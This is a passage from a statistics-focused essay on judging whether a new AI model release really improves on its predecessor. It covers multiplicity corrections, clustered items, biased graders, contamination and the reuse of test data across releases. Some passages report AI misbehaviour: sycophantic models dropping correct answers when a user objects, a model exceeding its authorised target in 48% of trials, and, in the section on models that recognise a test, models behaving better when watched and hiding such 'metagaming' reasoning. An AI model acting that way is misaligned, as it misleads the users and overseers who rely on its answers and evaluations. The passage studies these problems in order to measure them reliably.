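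The choice of prompt can matter far more. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) study sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give up a correct answer when a user objects. They tested Qwen2.5-3B and the newer Qwen3-4B on 36 questions that both answer correctly when nobody objects. The prompts included an instruction to reply with a single letter, so that a program could grade the answers. Moving this instruction from the user's objection to the original question, and slightly changing its wording, made the older model give in 19.0 points more often and the newer model 7.8 points less often. This increased the newer model's measured advantage by 27 points. A developer who tried both prompts and reported the more flattering result could make an update look much better than it was.

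Choosing items by the predecessor's results also creates a bias. Suppose both models get 89% of the 10,000 items right, and one model is right and the other wrong on 10%. The predecessor then fails 1,100 items, and the new model gets 500 of those right. On a slice built from the predecessor's failures, the new model would score 45% and the predecessor 0%, although the two are equally accurate overall. Developers have good reason to collect such failures to check whether an update fixes them, but these items can't be used to judge whether the new model is better in general.

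The remedy is a dated plan that fixes the slices, items, prompts, grader and tests before anyone runs the suite on the new model. The developer needs scores to choose a checkpoint and should get them from separate items. A slice that looks interesting afterwards is worth following up, but any claim about it needs evidence from fresh items.

### Which tests belong to the family

The plan also has to specify which tests share the 5% familywise error rate, because statistical theory doesn't determine this. For example, Gupta and colleagues apply Holm's correction to the 27-point difference between the two Qwen models (p = 0.0059) as part of three different families of tests.

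| Family | Number of tests | Rank of this p-value | Holm threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main hypotheses | 6 | 4th | 0.0167 | Yes |
| All tests of where the instruction goes | 13 | 2nd | 0.0042 | No |
| Nearly every comparison in the paper | 41 | 18th | 0.0021 | No |

The paper adopts the family of six, arguing that a correction shouldn't penalise a hypothesis for being replicated or give a control the same weight as a main claim. This is reasonable, but researchers could make the same argument after seeing which family preserved their result, so it is more convincing in a plan written beforehand. The paper also says the grouping changes whether one result passes, but its tables show a second, a comparison with a p-value of 0.0162 that passes among the six tests and fails among the 41.

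The choice of family changes which tests the 5% familywise error rate covers and how much power each test has, without making any single test invalid. A developer with 20 slices, three prompts and two graders could count either 20 tests or 120, and the difference needed for significance on a slice would then be 4.0 or 4.7 points, respectively.

One workable rule is to put all the tests that could make the same statement false in one family. If an announcement will list the slices that improved, the family includes the test for every slice that could have been listed. Chandrahas's correction for model rankings follows this rule, because it also covers comparisons that a user might not report. A check that the grader works can stay outside the family, because nobody will announce its result as an improvement. Publishing the uncorrected p-values too would let readers who prefer another family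 apply their own correction.

### What the items represent

The standard error describes how much a result would vary if the developer drew new items from the same population. But people wrote or collected most test items rather than drawing them at random, so the population is hypothetical, made up of all the items the same people might have produced in the same way.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, solved 49, giving an exact 95% confidence interval of 89% to 99.9% for its success rate. The organisers invited experts they knew, and they acknowledge that this influenced the mix of topics. The interval therefore applies only to further problems of the same kind from similar contributors, not to the problems that physicists in general bring to the agent.

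A 2023 dispute shows how much the choice of items can matter. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, partly by asking them whether numbers were prime. In the first version of the study, all 500 numbers were prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

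In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested the March and June versions of the model on 500 composite numbers. The March version almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, neither version could really tell whether a number was prime, and the update had changed the model's behaviour without reducing its capability.

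Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own. GPT-4's accuracy on the combined set still fell, but by much less. Their paper appeared in the *Harvard Data Science Review* (Price, *Journal Article*, 2024).

| Numbers tested | March accuracy | June accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% | −95 points |
| 500 primes and 500 composites | 84.0% | 51.1% | −33 points |
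| All whole numbers from 1,000 to 20,000 (calculated) | 73% | 89% | +16 points |

If the primes gave the same results in both versions of the study, the last row follows from the other two, and accuracy on composites rose from about 70% to almost 100%. Only 11% of the whole numbers in this range are prime, so a random sample from the range would have shown a large improvement. The June model scores worse only if more than about 24% of the items are prime.

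The two groups also used different kinds of composite numbers. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even, and the March model could easily recognise those as composite. Narayanan and Kapoor avoided this by using only products of two primes, both above 30.

Each difference in the table is many standard errors wide, so it would remain significant after correction for any plausible number of tests. The error rate is correct for a claim about this particular mix of numbers, but treating the mix as a measure of mathematical ability is a mistake.

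To support a claim about users, a developer can draw items at random from real use, where privacy allows, and weight each slice by its share of that use. Otherwise the developer should limit the claim to the suite. Reporting how much the weights would have to change to reverse the result, like the 24% here, would also help.

### Items that share a passage, a template or a mistake

The standard error formula assumes that items are independent, but many suites contain clusters, such as ten questions about one passage or ten versions of one template. Chandra and colleagues report that the agent using GLM 5.3 solved 26 problems without web access and only 21 with it. The difference came largely from a set of linked problems, where the agent with web access made a sign error early on and carried it through the set.

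If each cluster has $m$ items and the item differences within it have correlation $r$, the variance of the slice average is

$$\frac{f}{n}\left[1 + (m-1)r\right].$$

In a paired comparison, $r$ measures whether the two models' results differ in the same way across a cluster. A template that causes errors only in the new model raises $r$, but a passage that is equally hard for both models doesn't, because the difficulty cancels out.

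Suppose each 500-item slice in the running example consists of 50 clusters of ten items, with a correlation of 0.3. The variance is then $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$ times what the developer thinks it is, and the true standard error is 2.72 points instead of 1.41. The Bonferroni threshold for 20 slices is 2.81 supposed standard errors, but only 1.46 true ones. An unchanged slice passes it 7.2% of the time instead of 0.25%, so the FWER is

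$$1 - (1 - 0.072)^{20} \approx 78\%.$$

| Correlation within clusters | True standard error on a slice | FWER after Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 points | 5% |
| 0.05 | 1.70 points | 18% |
| 0.1 | 1.95 points | 34% |
| 0.3 | 2.72 points | 78% |

Even a correlation of 0.05, too small to notice by reading the items, more than triples the error rate. Small mistakes in the standard error matter more after a multiplicity correction because the correction uses the far tail of the distribution.

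In simulations by Mandujano Reyes, accounting for clusters multiplied the standard error of a single model's score by about 1.4 to 2.1, and Miller found factors of up to 3 on real benchmarks. The factor may be smaller for a paired difference, since difficulty shared by both models cancels.

To correct for this, the developer treats each cluster as one unit, averaging the item differences within it and calculating the standard error from the 50 averages. A permutation test reverses the signs of all the differences in a cluster together. With only 50 averages, the standard error is uncertain, so the normal threshold would leave an FWER of about 7%. The corresponding t-distribution raises the threshold from 2.81 to 2.94 standard errors. Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster, and Chandrahas's library resamples such clusters whole.

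More elaborate models need care because they can miss weak clustering. When Mandujano Reyes first fitted a standard random-effects model to weakly clustered simulated data, the model estimated the cluster effect as zero. A developer relying on that estimate would have concluded that the items were independent.

The correct analysis restores the error rate, but the corrected threshold for a gain rises from 4.0 to 8.0 points because the slice's 500 items carry only about as much information as 135 independent ones. Writing more questions about the same passages reduces the standard error only slightly. Doubling each cluster to 20 items lowers it from 2.72 to 2.59 points, while doubling the number of clusters lowers it to 1.92.

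### Overlapping and translated slices

Clusters can also span slices. Suppose the 20 slices are the same 500 questions in 20 languages. The questions within a language may be independent. If they are, each slice test is valid, and Bonferroni still controls the FWER even though the tests are correlated.

The overall test, though, is invalid if it treats the suite's 10,000 items as independent, because they form 500 clusters of 20. If the correlation between translations is 0.3, the overall standard error is 0.82 points instead of 0.32. A developer who ignored the clustering would wrongly announce an overall gain 26% of the time. Fisher's method, which assumes independent slices, would wrongly reject the global null about 20% of the time.

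Slices that share items cause the same kind of dependence. To simulate the largest change expected by chance, a developer should toss one coin per flipped item and use the result in every slice that contains the item, because separate tosses for each slice would leave out this dependence.

Overlap between slices also affects how declines should be interpreted. Suppose 100 Spanish medical questions belong to both a 500-item Spanish slice and a 500-item medical slice. If accuracy on those 100 falls by 15 points and nothing else changes, accuracy on both slices falls by 3 points. The loss is confined to Spanish medical questions, but if both slices are flagged, a reader could conclude that the model has become worse at Spanish and at medicine in general. The developer should check the shared items separately before reporting either decline.

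### Why no correction removes bias

Random errors average out over enough items. Bias doesn't, because it pushes every measurement in the same direction. If a suite overstates the new model's gain on a slice by $b$ points, a test at level $a$ wrongly finds an improvement with probability

$$1 - \Phi\left(z_{1-a} - \frac{b}{\mathrm{SE}}\right).$$

A multiplicity correction raises $z_{1-a}$, while adding items reduces the standard error and so increases $b/\mathrm{SE}$. The table shows the FWER for 20 slices after Bonferroni when no slice has really changed.

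| Bias in favour of the new model | 500 items per slice | 2,000 items per slice | 5,000 items per slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 points | 13% | 30% | 61% |
| 1 point | 30% | 82% | 99.9% |
| 2 points | 82% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

When the comparison is biased, a larger suite makes a false finding more likely, and a stricter alpha doesn't solve this. With a 1-point bias and 5,000 items per slice, the developer would still make a false claim 63% of the time even if the familywise limit were 0.001 instead of 0.05.

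The same bias hides real losses. Suppose the new model is 3 points worse on a 500-item slice, but the suite's bias shifts the measured difference by 2 points in its favour. An uncorrected alarm then detects the drop 17% of the time, compared with 68% without the bias. The non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin wrongly passes the slice 41% of the time, compared with 5% without the bias.

A developer who can show that the bias is at most 1 point could raise the threshold for claiming a gain by 1 point. This protects against false claims but reduces power somewhat. It is usually better to find the source of the bias and remove it.

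### Items in the training data

Contamination means that a model has seen test items or their answers during training. It tends to favour the newer model, because the items have had more time to spread. In a talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed it as one of three hard problems in evaluating language models, along with sensitivity to prompts and doubt about whether a test measures what it is meant to.

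Suppose 50 of a slice's 500 items leaked after the predecessor was trained, and the new model memorised their answers. If both models would otherwise get 40 of the 50 right, the new model gains ten items, or 2 percentage points, with no improvement in ability.

Keeping items private helps but may not be enough. Chandra and colleagues collected unpublished problems, but some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve them, so the team could not rule out a leak.

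To check directly for leaked answers, the developer can compare the new model's gain on old items with its gain on items written after both models were trained. With 100 fresh items per slice, or 2,000 in all, a one-sided test has 80% power if leaked answers add an average of 1.9 points to the gain on old items. The fresh items must match the old ones in topic and difficulty, or a difference between the two sets could be mistaken for a leak. If the gain is larger on the old items, the developer should base the release decision on the fresh ones.

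### Graders that favour one model

A grader that makes mistakes equally often for both models mostly reduces power, but one that makes more mistakes on the new model's answers biases the comparison. If both models are right 89% of the time, and the grader rejects 2% of the predecessor's correct answers and 5% of the new model's, the new model appears to score 2.7 points lower.

A change of format alone can lower a model's score. When Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4's programming, they checked whether the whole reply would run as code. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the June model had started to add explanatory text, which made a reply fail even if the program inside it was correct.

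The same length limit can also cut off more replies in one condition than in another. In one test by Gupta and colleagues, Qwen3-4B reached the limit in 21% of replies with one prompt and 38% with another. The grader counted these unfinished replies as not giving in to the user. A further analysis showed that this hardly affected their comparison, but a new model that writes longer answers than its predecessor could easily lose points by reaching the limit more often.

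The same team compared their AI grader with four people on 48 replies. The grader agreed with the majority at least as well as the people agreed with one another. When it disagreed, it nearly always rejected an answer that the people had accepted. The researchers found this error roughly equal across the conditions they were comparing and concluded that it should largely cancel. The reasoning is sound, but eight replies per condition are weak evidence that the error was equal. To detect the difference between the 2% and 5% rejection rates above with 80% power, a developer would need people to check about 460 correct answers from each model.

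An easier first step is to test the grader on cases where the right result is known. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Singh, Le and colleagues, 2026) did this with a score meant to detect unspoken reasoning. The score was also high on simple arithmetic and factual questions that didn't need such reasoning, because it partly measured the length of the output. After an adjustment for length, seven of eight control results were no longer significantly positive. A developer could show the grader equally good answers written in each model's usual style. A systematic preference for one style would reveal a bias before it affected the release comparison.

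### Wrong answer keys

Wrong answer keys matter most when they match the predecessor's mistakes. Suppose 15 of the 500 keys on a slice contain a common error that the predecessor also makes. A new model that answers those 15 items correctly is marked wrong on all of them, and performance on the slice appears to have fallen by 3 points.

As models improve, errors in the test account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes. Chandra and colleagues initially marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems besides the one it ultimately failed. When the contributing experts checked again, they found errors in their own solutions to those problems, all of which Astra had answered correctly.

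Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* Physicists reviewed apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol on six benchmarks. On the three whose questions came from existing exercises and exams, only four of 152 apparent errors were the model's own. The rest came from flawed questions, wrong answer keys or faulty grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key had $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is the same quantity.

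Correcting such errors can reverse a comparison. On PHYBench, one of these three benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol initially scored 26.5% and Claude Fable 5 scored 39.5%. After the review, they scored 90.2% and 87.6%.

The original ranking was clearly unreliable, but the new one isn't strong evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is better. Its final lead is about two of the 87 remaining questions, and the team had also changed the grader. More importantly, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so they could remove flawed questions that had lowered its score but not those that had lowered only Fable 5's.

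A fair audit has to treat the two models alike. Reviewers should not know which model wrote each answer, and they should check every item that either model failed. On a 500-item slice where both models score 89% and the flip rate is 10%, that means checking 80 items. Reviewers should also check a sample of the items that both models passed, since both answers can match an incorrect key.

### Scores near the ceiling

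A test can show little improvement when the predecessor's score is already almost perfect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench. Even a better successor could not score higher on ExploitBench.

A ceiling effect doesn't raise the FWER, but it leaves little power to detect gains. If the predecessor scores 98% on a 500-item slice, it fails only ten items. After a Bonferroni correction for 20 slices, the new model reaches significance on the exact sign test only if it fixes at least nine of those ten without failing any item the predecessor passed.

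Non-inferiority tests have the opposite problem of becoming too easy to pass. Suppose only 25 of the 500 items are hard enough to separate the models, and the new model is 20 points worse on those. Its score on the whole slice falls by only 1 point. With a flip rate of 2%, the new model passes a 3-point margin about 94% of the time. The test is valid for the slice as a whole, but its result gives almost no information about how well the model serves users who ask hard questions.

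Low rates cause a similar difficulty. Qwen3-4B gave in to objections so rarely on multiple-choice questions that Gupta and colleagues had little room to measure a further decrease. They therefore also tested it with open-ended questions, where it gave in 35.6% of the time. Naming a specific answer in the objection still had a smaller effect on Qwen3-4B than on the other models, so a lack of room is unlikely to explain the difference.

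When scores on a slice are near perfect, a developer can add harder items before the comparison. Choosing items because the predecessor failed them would favour the new model, so expert ratings or the results of an unrelated third model are better guides to difficulty. If the slice must stay easy, the developer can set a narrower margin so that a small drop still counts.

### Models that recognise a test

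All these comparisons also assume that a model behaves in the test as it would in use. A model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested, a concern Mowshowitz raised about GPT-6.2 Astra.

If one model recognises tests more often than the other, their measured failure rates can differ even when their real failure rates are the same. Suppose both models break a rule in 10% of real cases but never when they recognise a test. If the predecessor recognises 20% of the test cases and the new model recognises 50%, their measured failure rates are 8% and 5%. The new model appears 3 points safer, although users would see no change. Adding more test cases would make this false improvement more likely to reach statistical significance.

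Evaluation awareness is a problem even when the difference between models is very large. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A difference that large would survive any multiplicity correction. But in a note added to GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and advises reading such results together with the evidence on evaluation awareness.

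Removing every case in which the model mentions a test is not a reliable fix. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario, and warns that a model may stop putting such reasoning into readable words during training. The remaining cases would therefore include some that the model had recognised as tests without saying so, and the selection of cases would differ between models.

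A better check is to run both models on several versions of the same scenario, from obviously artificial to highly realistic. If the new model's advantage shrinks as the scenarios become more realistic, recognition of the test is a likely cause. The developer can also score random samples of real sessions in the same way, first with the predecessor and then during a limited release of the new model. Without such evidence, the developer can claim only that the new model behaves better in tests.

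## Successive releases and reused test data

Suppose a developer accepts a loss of up to 3 points on any slice, and each of five successive releases scores 2 points lower in Spanish than its immediate predecessor. Every release stays within the margin, but the fifth scores 10 points lower in Spanish than the original model.

With 500 Spanish items, a regression alarm with a Bonferroni correction for 20 slices detects a 2-point drop 8% of the time. If five successive releases each lose 2 points and the developer tests each one on fresh items, the alarm misses all five drops about 65% of the time, or 7% without the correction. Comparing the final model directly with the original gives much more power because the total loss is 10 points. Even if those two models disagree on 20% of items, the corrected alarm detects that loss about 99% of the time.

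Requiring non-inferiority at each release doesn't solve the problem, and larger slices make it worse. A model that is 2 points worse than its predecessor passes a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin 17% of the time with 500 items and 94% of the time with 10,000. Passing is the correct result, because the loss is smaller than the margin.

### Acceptable updates that add up to a decline

Trial statisticians use the term "bio-creep" for the gradual decline in effectiveness that can happen when each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, study the same problem in diagnostic software. They consider it more serious there than for drugs because companies can change software quickly and cheaply.

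They call an update acceptable if it is non-inferior on every endpoint and superior on at least one. Write $m_k$ for a model's true performance on endpoint $k$ and $\varepsilon_k$ for the margin. The update is acceptable if

$$m_k(\text{new}) \ge m_k(\text{old}) - \varepsilon_k \ \text{ for every } k, \qquad m_k(\text{new}) > m_k(\text{old}) \ \text{ for at least one } k.$$

This resembles the Spotify rule, except that any endpoint can supply the required improvement. For a release, the endpoints could be the 20 slices.

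A series of acceptable updates can produce a model that is worse on every endpoint. Suppose the margin is 5 points and the two endpoints are sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. The first update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25. The second raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both endpoints by 1.25 points.

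### Which earlier version to compare with

Feng and colleagues simulate a company that keeps proposing updates of this kind. Each update is worse by half the margin on one endpoint and better by a quarter of the margin on the other. In a second simulation, the proposed models improve for a while and then alternate between getting worse and getting better. Feng and colleagues consider this more realistic, since few companies would submit only bad updates.

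Each simulation includes several approval policies. "Reset" compares an update with the latest approved version, and "Baseline" compares it with the first, both at the 0.05 level. Two other policies, BAC and BABR, require an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. "Fixed" never approves an update.

| Policy | Steady decline: updates approved | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: updates approved | Rise and fall: final sensitivity |
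|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| Reset | 8.9 | 71.5% | 2.7 | 80.1% |
| Baseline | 1.2 | 77.9% | 42.4 | 74.9% |
| BAC | 1.0 | 77.8% | 1.9 | 79.9% |
| BABR | 0.9 | 77.7% | 1.9 | 79.9% |

The figures are averages over 50 runs. Specificity follows almost the same pattern. In the first simulation, both endpoints fall by about 7 points under Reset, which is more than the margin allows for a single update. Baseline prevents most of that decline because its reference stays fixed.

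In the second simulation, Baseline does badly for the same reason. The models soon become much better than the first version, so an update can lose most of that progress and still pass. Reset does slightly better than the policies that control the error rate, because it tests each update at a higher significance level and so approves good ones sooner.

Reset therefore fails only when the proposed updates keep getting worse. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to submit a series of models that are worse overall, but performance on a slice that nobody is trying to improve, such as a rarely used language, could easily decline for several releases in a row.

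Comparing a new model with both the first version and its immediate predecessor can still miss a large decline. Suppose the first model scores 80% on a slice, the second 86%, the third 83% and the fourth 80.5%. With a 3-point margin, the fourth model passes both comparisons, since it scores above the first and only 2.5 points below the third. But it is 5.5 points below the second, which is a large drop for people who used that version.

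### Spending and regaining alpha

A model whose performance has fallen by exactly the non-inferiority margin has a 5% chance of passing a single test. If a developer submits ten such models and each is tested on fresh items, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The two error-controlling policies limit this risk by giving a series of updates a shared allowance of alpha.

BAC is short for "bad approval count". A bad approval is an update that is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. The policy limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. If $\alpha_t$ is the significance level for the update proposed at time $t$, the levels in the window must satisfy

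$$\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{window}} \alpha_t \le \alpha.$$

In the simulations, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the window covers 15 time points. A company that tests four updates at 0.05 each has used its whole allowance. It regains 0.05 when the first of those tests leaves the window, and can then test another update. The company could instead spread the allowance evenly, at about 0.013 per update.

The chance of at least one bad approval is never greater than the expected number of bad approvals, so the policy also limits the familywise error rate within the window to 0.2. Comparing an update with several earlier versions uses no extra alpha, because the company tests against them in a fixed order, from oldest to newest.

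The window's length is a compromise. If the window never ended, the company would keep spending alpha without regaining any, and its tests would eventually have almost no power. If it were very short, bad approvals could build up over the years. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their two policies cannot control errors indefinitely without a large loss in the software's average performance over time. They suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

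BABR, the "bad approval and benchmark ratios" policy, also lets a company earn alpha by improving its software. A benchmark is an approved version that has proved superior to the previous benchmark. If the company has found $B$ new benchmarks in the window, its allowance becomes

$$\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{window}} \alpha_t \le \alpha(1 + B).$$

One new benchmark therefore raises the allowance from 0.2 to 0.4. The same limit applies within every shorter window, and the tests for new benchmarks have a separate allowance. Approving a model does not by itself add to the allowance, because a company could otherwise gain alpha each time it switched between two similar models.

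These protections delay some good updates. In a simulation where each proposed model is 4 points better than the current one on both endpoints, sensitivity averages 77.1% over the whole period under Reset, 75.7% under BABR and 75.3% under BAC. (The paper's text gives a 4-point gap between the final models under BABR and Reset, but its table shows no gap.)

A developer with small slices would face longer delays. On a 500-item slice with a 3-point margin, testing at the 0.013 level instead of 0.05 lowers an unchanged model's chance of passing from 68% to 46%.

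Requiring non-inferiority to every earlier version also reduces power. Suppose a new model and five earlier versions are equally good on a slice, any two disagree on 10% of items, and their chance variations are independent. The new model passes a comparison with one earlier version 68% of the time but passes all five only 34% of the time, even with each test at the full 0.05 level. To pass all five, it has to score close to the highest of the earlier versions' measured scores, which chance makes about 1.2 points too high on average.

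### When the population changes

The error guarantees for BAC and BABR assume that the patient population and the source of the data stay the same. They also require new data for each round of testing, with reliable labels showing which patients had the condition. The tests combine data from several periods, so they can mislead if an update is better in some periods and worse in others.

Feng and colleagues simulate this with updates that are worse on average than the current version but temporarily look better. BAC sometimes approves them at those moments, and sensitivity averages 68.7% over the whole period, compared with 71.2% if the company never updates the software. When performance varies over time but the updates are always worse than the current version, the simulated error rate stays low.

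*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) presents a method for approving updates when the population changes over time. The method uses many approval strategies, from very cautious to very permissive, and gives more weight to those that have worked well on recent data. The software can also decline to make a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss. If the population changes only gradually, the software's average loss is at most that fixed loss plus a margin.

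In simulations, the method approves good updates quickly when the data are stable and abstains more often when performance keeps dropping. It needs freshly labelled data at every step, which may be practical in a hospital that later learns each patient's outcome, but the developer of a general-purpose model would have to pay people to grade new answers. The guarantee also covers only the average loss, so performance on a small slice could still get much worse.

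### Adapting to a test set

Developers often use the same test items for many releases. Even if they never train on those items, they keep changes that raised the score and drop those that lowered it. Some of the changes they keep will have raised the score on those particular items only by chance.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) show how misleading results can become when test data are reused. They measure performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Four of the six authors work at the FDA.

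In one simulation, a developer starts with the best possible model, so every change makes it worse. The developer tests 50 changes on the same 100 cases, each at the 0.10 level with no correction. Whenever a change passes, the developer pushes further in the same direction. At least one worse model passes in 75% of runs. By the end, the test results seem to show that AUC has risen by at least 0.02, but it has fallen by 0.025 on average.

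This is close to a worst case, since the developer is trying to exploit a very small test set. But the developer does it using only a series of approvals and refusals, without seeing the test cases or the scores.

Limiting the feedback to approvals and refusals also makes the problem manageable. The developer chooses the first update before seeing any result. The second can depend on whether the first passed, so there are two possible second updates, then four possible third updates, and so on. For $T$ updates, the number of possible tests is

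$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{T-1} = 2^T - 1.$$

A correction that covers all of them protects against a false approval whatever the developer decides to try next. For the 10,000-item suite in the running example, a Bonferroni correction gives these thresholds for the overall difference:

| What the developer tests | Possible tests | Overall gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 0.52 points |
| 15 models chosen in advance | 15 | 0.86 points |
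| 15 models, each chosen after the earlier verdicts | 32,767 | 1.48 points |

The threshold nearly triples from the first row to the last. If the developer also saw the scores, far more next steps would be possible, and the correction would have to be even larger.

### Getting more from a reused test set

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary here because most of the possible tests are never run and successive versions of a model tend to be similar. Feng and colleagues recover some of the lost power by adapting the graphical method used in clinical trials to pass alpha between hypotheses.

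Each possible test is a point on the graph with its own share of alpha. If a test approves an update, its alpha passes to the tests that would follow. In the simulations, 80% goes to the next test and 80% of the remainder to the one after that. A test that doesn't approve an update passes on no alpha, so a developer who submits many weak updates will run short of it.

One of their procedures also uses the correlation between versions. Suppose two similar updates both fail to improve on the original model. If the first is correctly refused, the second probably will be too, so testing it adds little to the overall chance of a false approval. The procedure can therefore give the second update a less strict threshold. The calculation needs models that the developer has actually built, so it covers only runs of refusals since the last approval.

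In another procedure, the developer must specify in advance exactly how the model would be updated if nobody looked at the test results, including the data, the amount of training and how the settings will be chosen. The procedure reserves some alpha for these hypothetical models, which are never deployed and whose results are never revealed. It has more power when the real updates are closer to the plan.

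The main power simulation uses 800 test cases and allows 15 tests. The developer keeps retraining a model on new data and submits a version only if it seems to have at least an even chance of passing. Each submitted version is compared with the original model, and each approval raises the required improvement in AUC by 0.01, which makes a slow decline unlikely.

| Procedure | Average number of updates approved |
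|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2 |
| Recycled alpha | 4.5 |
| Recycled alpha and correlation between tested versions | 5 |
| Recycled alpha and correlation with a planned series | 5.5 |

The final model has an average AUC of 0.80 under the last procedure and 0.75 under Bonferroni. Recycling alpha accounts for most of the additional approvals, and using the correlation adds at most one more. Recycling has an advantage in this simulation because most of the proposed updates are good.

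The procedures rank in the same order on real intensive-care data, with models that predict dangerous drops in blood pressure and a test set of 500 hospital admissions. The differences are smaller because these models improve quickly at first and then level off.

### What the FDA asks of medical software

A predetermined change control plan lets a company get approval for future software updates in advance. The company describes the planned changes, how it will test them, and their benefits and risks. If an update follows the approved plan, the company doesn't need to apply again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* explains what to include for devices that use AI. The FDA issued the final guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 (on August 18, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens) with the same title and purpose.

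In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA recommends that companies compare each updated device with both the original and the last modified version, and describe the cumulative effect of all planned changes. In one example, a company wants to reduce false alarms from software that warns of sudden decline in intensive-care patients, without losing much sensitivity. It sets the non-inferiority margin for sensitivity against the original device, so small losses can't accumulate beyond that margin unless a test wrongly finds an update non-inferior.

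The agency asks which high-risk subgroups need separate evaluation and how the company will notice changes in their results after an update. It also asks how the company will keep a gain in one measure, such as sensitivity, from causing an unacceptable loss in another. The test data should represent the intended patients, including intersectional groups. If an update fails its tests for a reason related to the plan and the company can't resolve the failure, the company must record the failure and not release the update.

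The FDA expects companies to collect new test cases for updates that need further training or testing. Developers should not have access to the test set while they work on the software, and the test cases should generally come from different sites than the training data. If a company plans to reuse test data, the agency asks how it will stop developers from learning "substantial information about the test data set and results".

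The agency poses many of these points as questions and leaves the choice of method to the company. The recommendations are not binding, and companies can still apply separately for each major change. In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff said that the document covers generative AI in medical devices but makes no specific recommendations for it.

### What a general-purpose developer could adopt

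The easiest step is to save every released model's answer to every test item. The developer can then compare a new model with any earlier version without rerunning the old one. The developer can regrade the saved answers if the grader changes, but has to rerun the old models if the prompts change, so it is worth keeping those models available. Doing so also lets the developer reverse a bad release, an option the FDA asks device makers to consider.

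Requiring non-inferiority to every past release is probably impractical for a developer with small slices. A reasonable alternative is to choose a few reference versions in advance, such as the first model and one release from each year, and compare every new model with those and its predecessor. Updating the references would stop the standard from becoming too easy, as it did under Baseline. The choice of references should not depend on which version scored highest on the suite, since that score is partly luck.

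Keeping test results from developers is harder, because they need to see failures to fix them. One solution is to let developers study one set of items freely and have a separate team hold another set for release decisions. That team should report only whether the model passed. If it gave a pass-or-fail verdict on each of the 20 slices, a single test could have more than a million possible outcomes, and the developer could respond differently to each one.

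Even a hidden test set eventually has to be replaced. The 2022 procedures divide a fixed alpha over a limited number of tests, and a developer who wants to continue after that needs new items. The moving window in the 2019 policies is no substitute for new items, because developers still remember what they learned from a test 15 releases ago, even if that test has left the window.

New items are also the only way to find out whether old ones still represent what people ask. Adding them gradually would let the developer compare the two sets. If a new model gains 3 points on items from earlier releases and nothing on equally difficult new ones, the developer has probably adapted to the old items or leaked them into the training data. To measure a long-term decline on the new items, the developer would have to run the earlier models on them, because no saved answers exist.

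## Other error criteria for many slices

A report with one false finding and a report with ten count equally towards the familywise error rate. This makes the rate a strict standard for a developer with 20 or more slices, and statisticians and economists have proposed looser ones. Each limits a different quantity, so the choice depends on what a false finding would lead people to do.

### The share of findings that are false

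The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of reported findings that are false, where the share counts as zero if nothing is reported. Cherian and Candès controlled the FDR for their flags. In 1995, Benjamini and Hochberg published the usual method for controlling it. To keep the FDR at or below 5% across $m$ slices, the developer takes three steps.

1. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
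2. Compare the $k$-th smallest with $0.05k/m$.
3. Find the largest $k$ that meets its threshold, and reject that null hypothesis and all those ranked before it.

Here is the procedure beside Holm's for ten slices tested for improvement.

| Slice | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Claimed under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.0001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | Both |
| Mathematics | 0.0002 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | Both |
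| Science | 0.0005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | Both |
| Law | 0.001 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | Both |
| Spanish | 0.017 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| Medicine | 0.024 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| Finance | 0.038 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | Neither |
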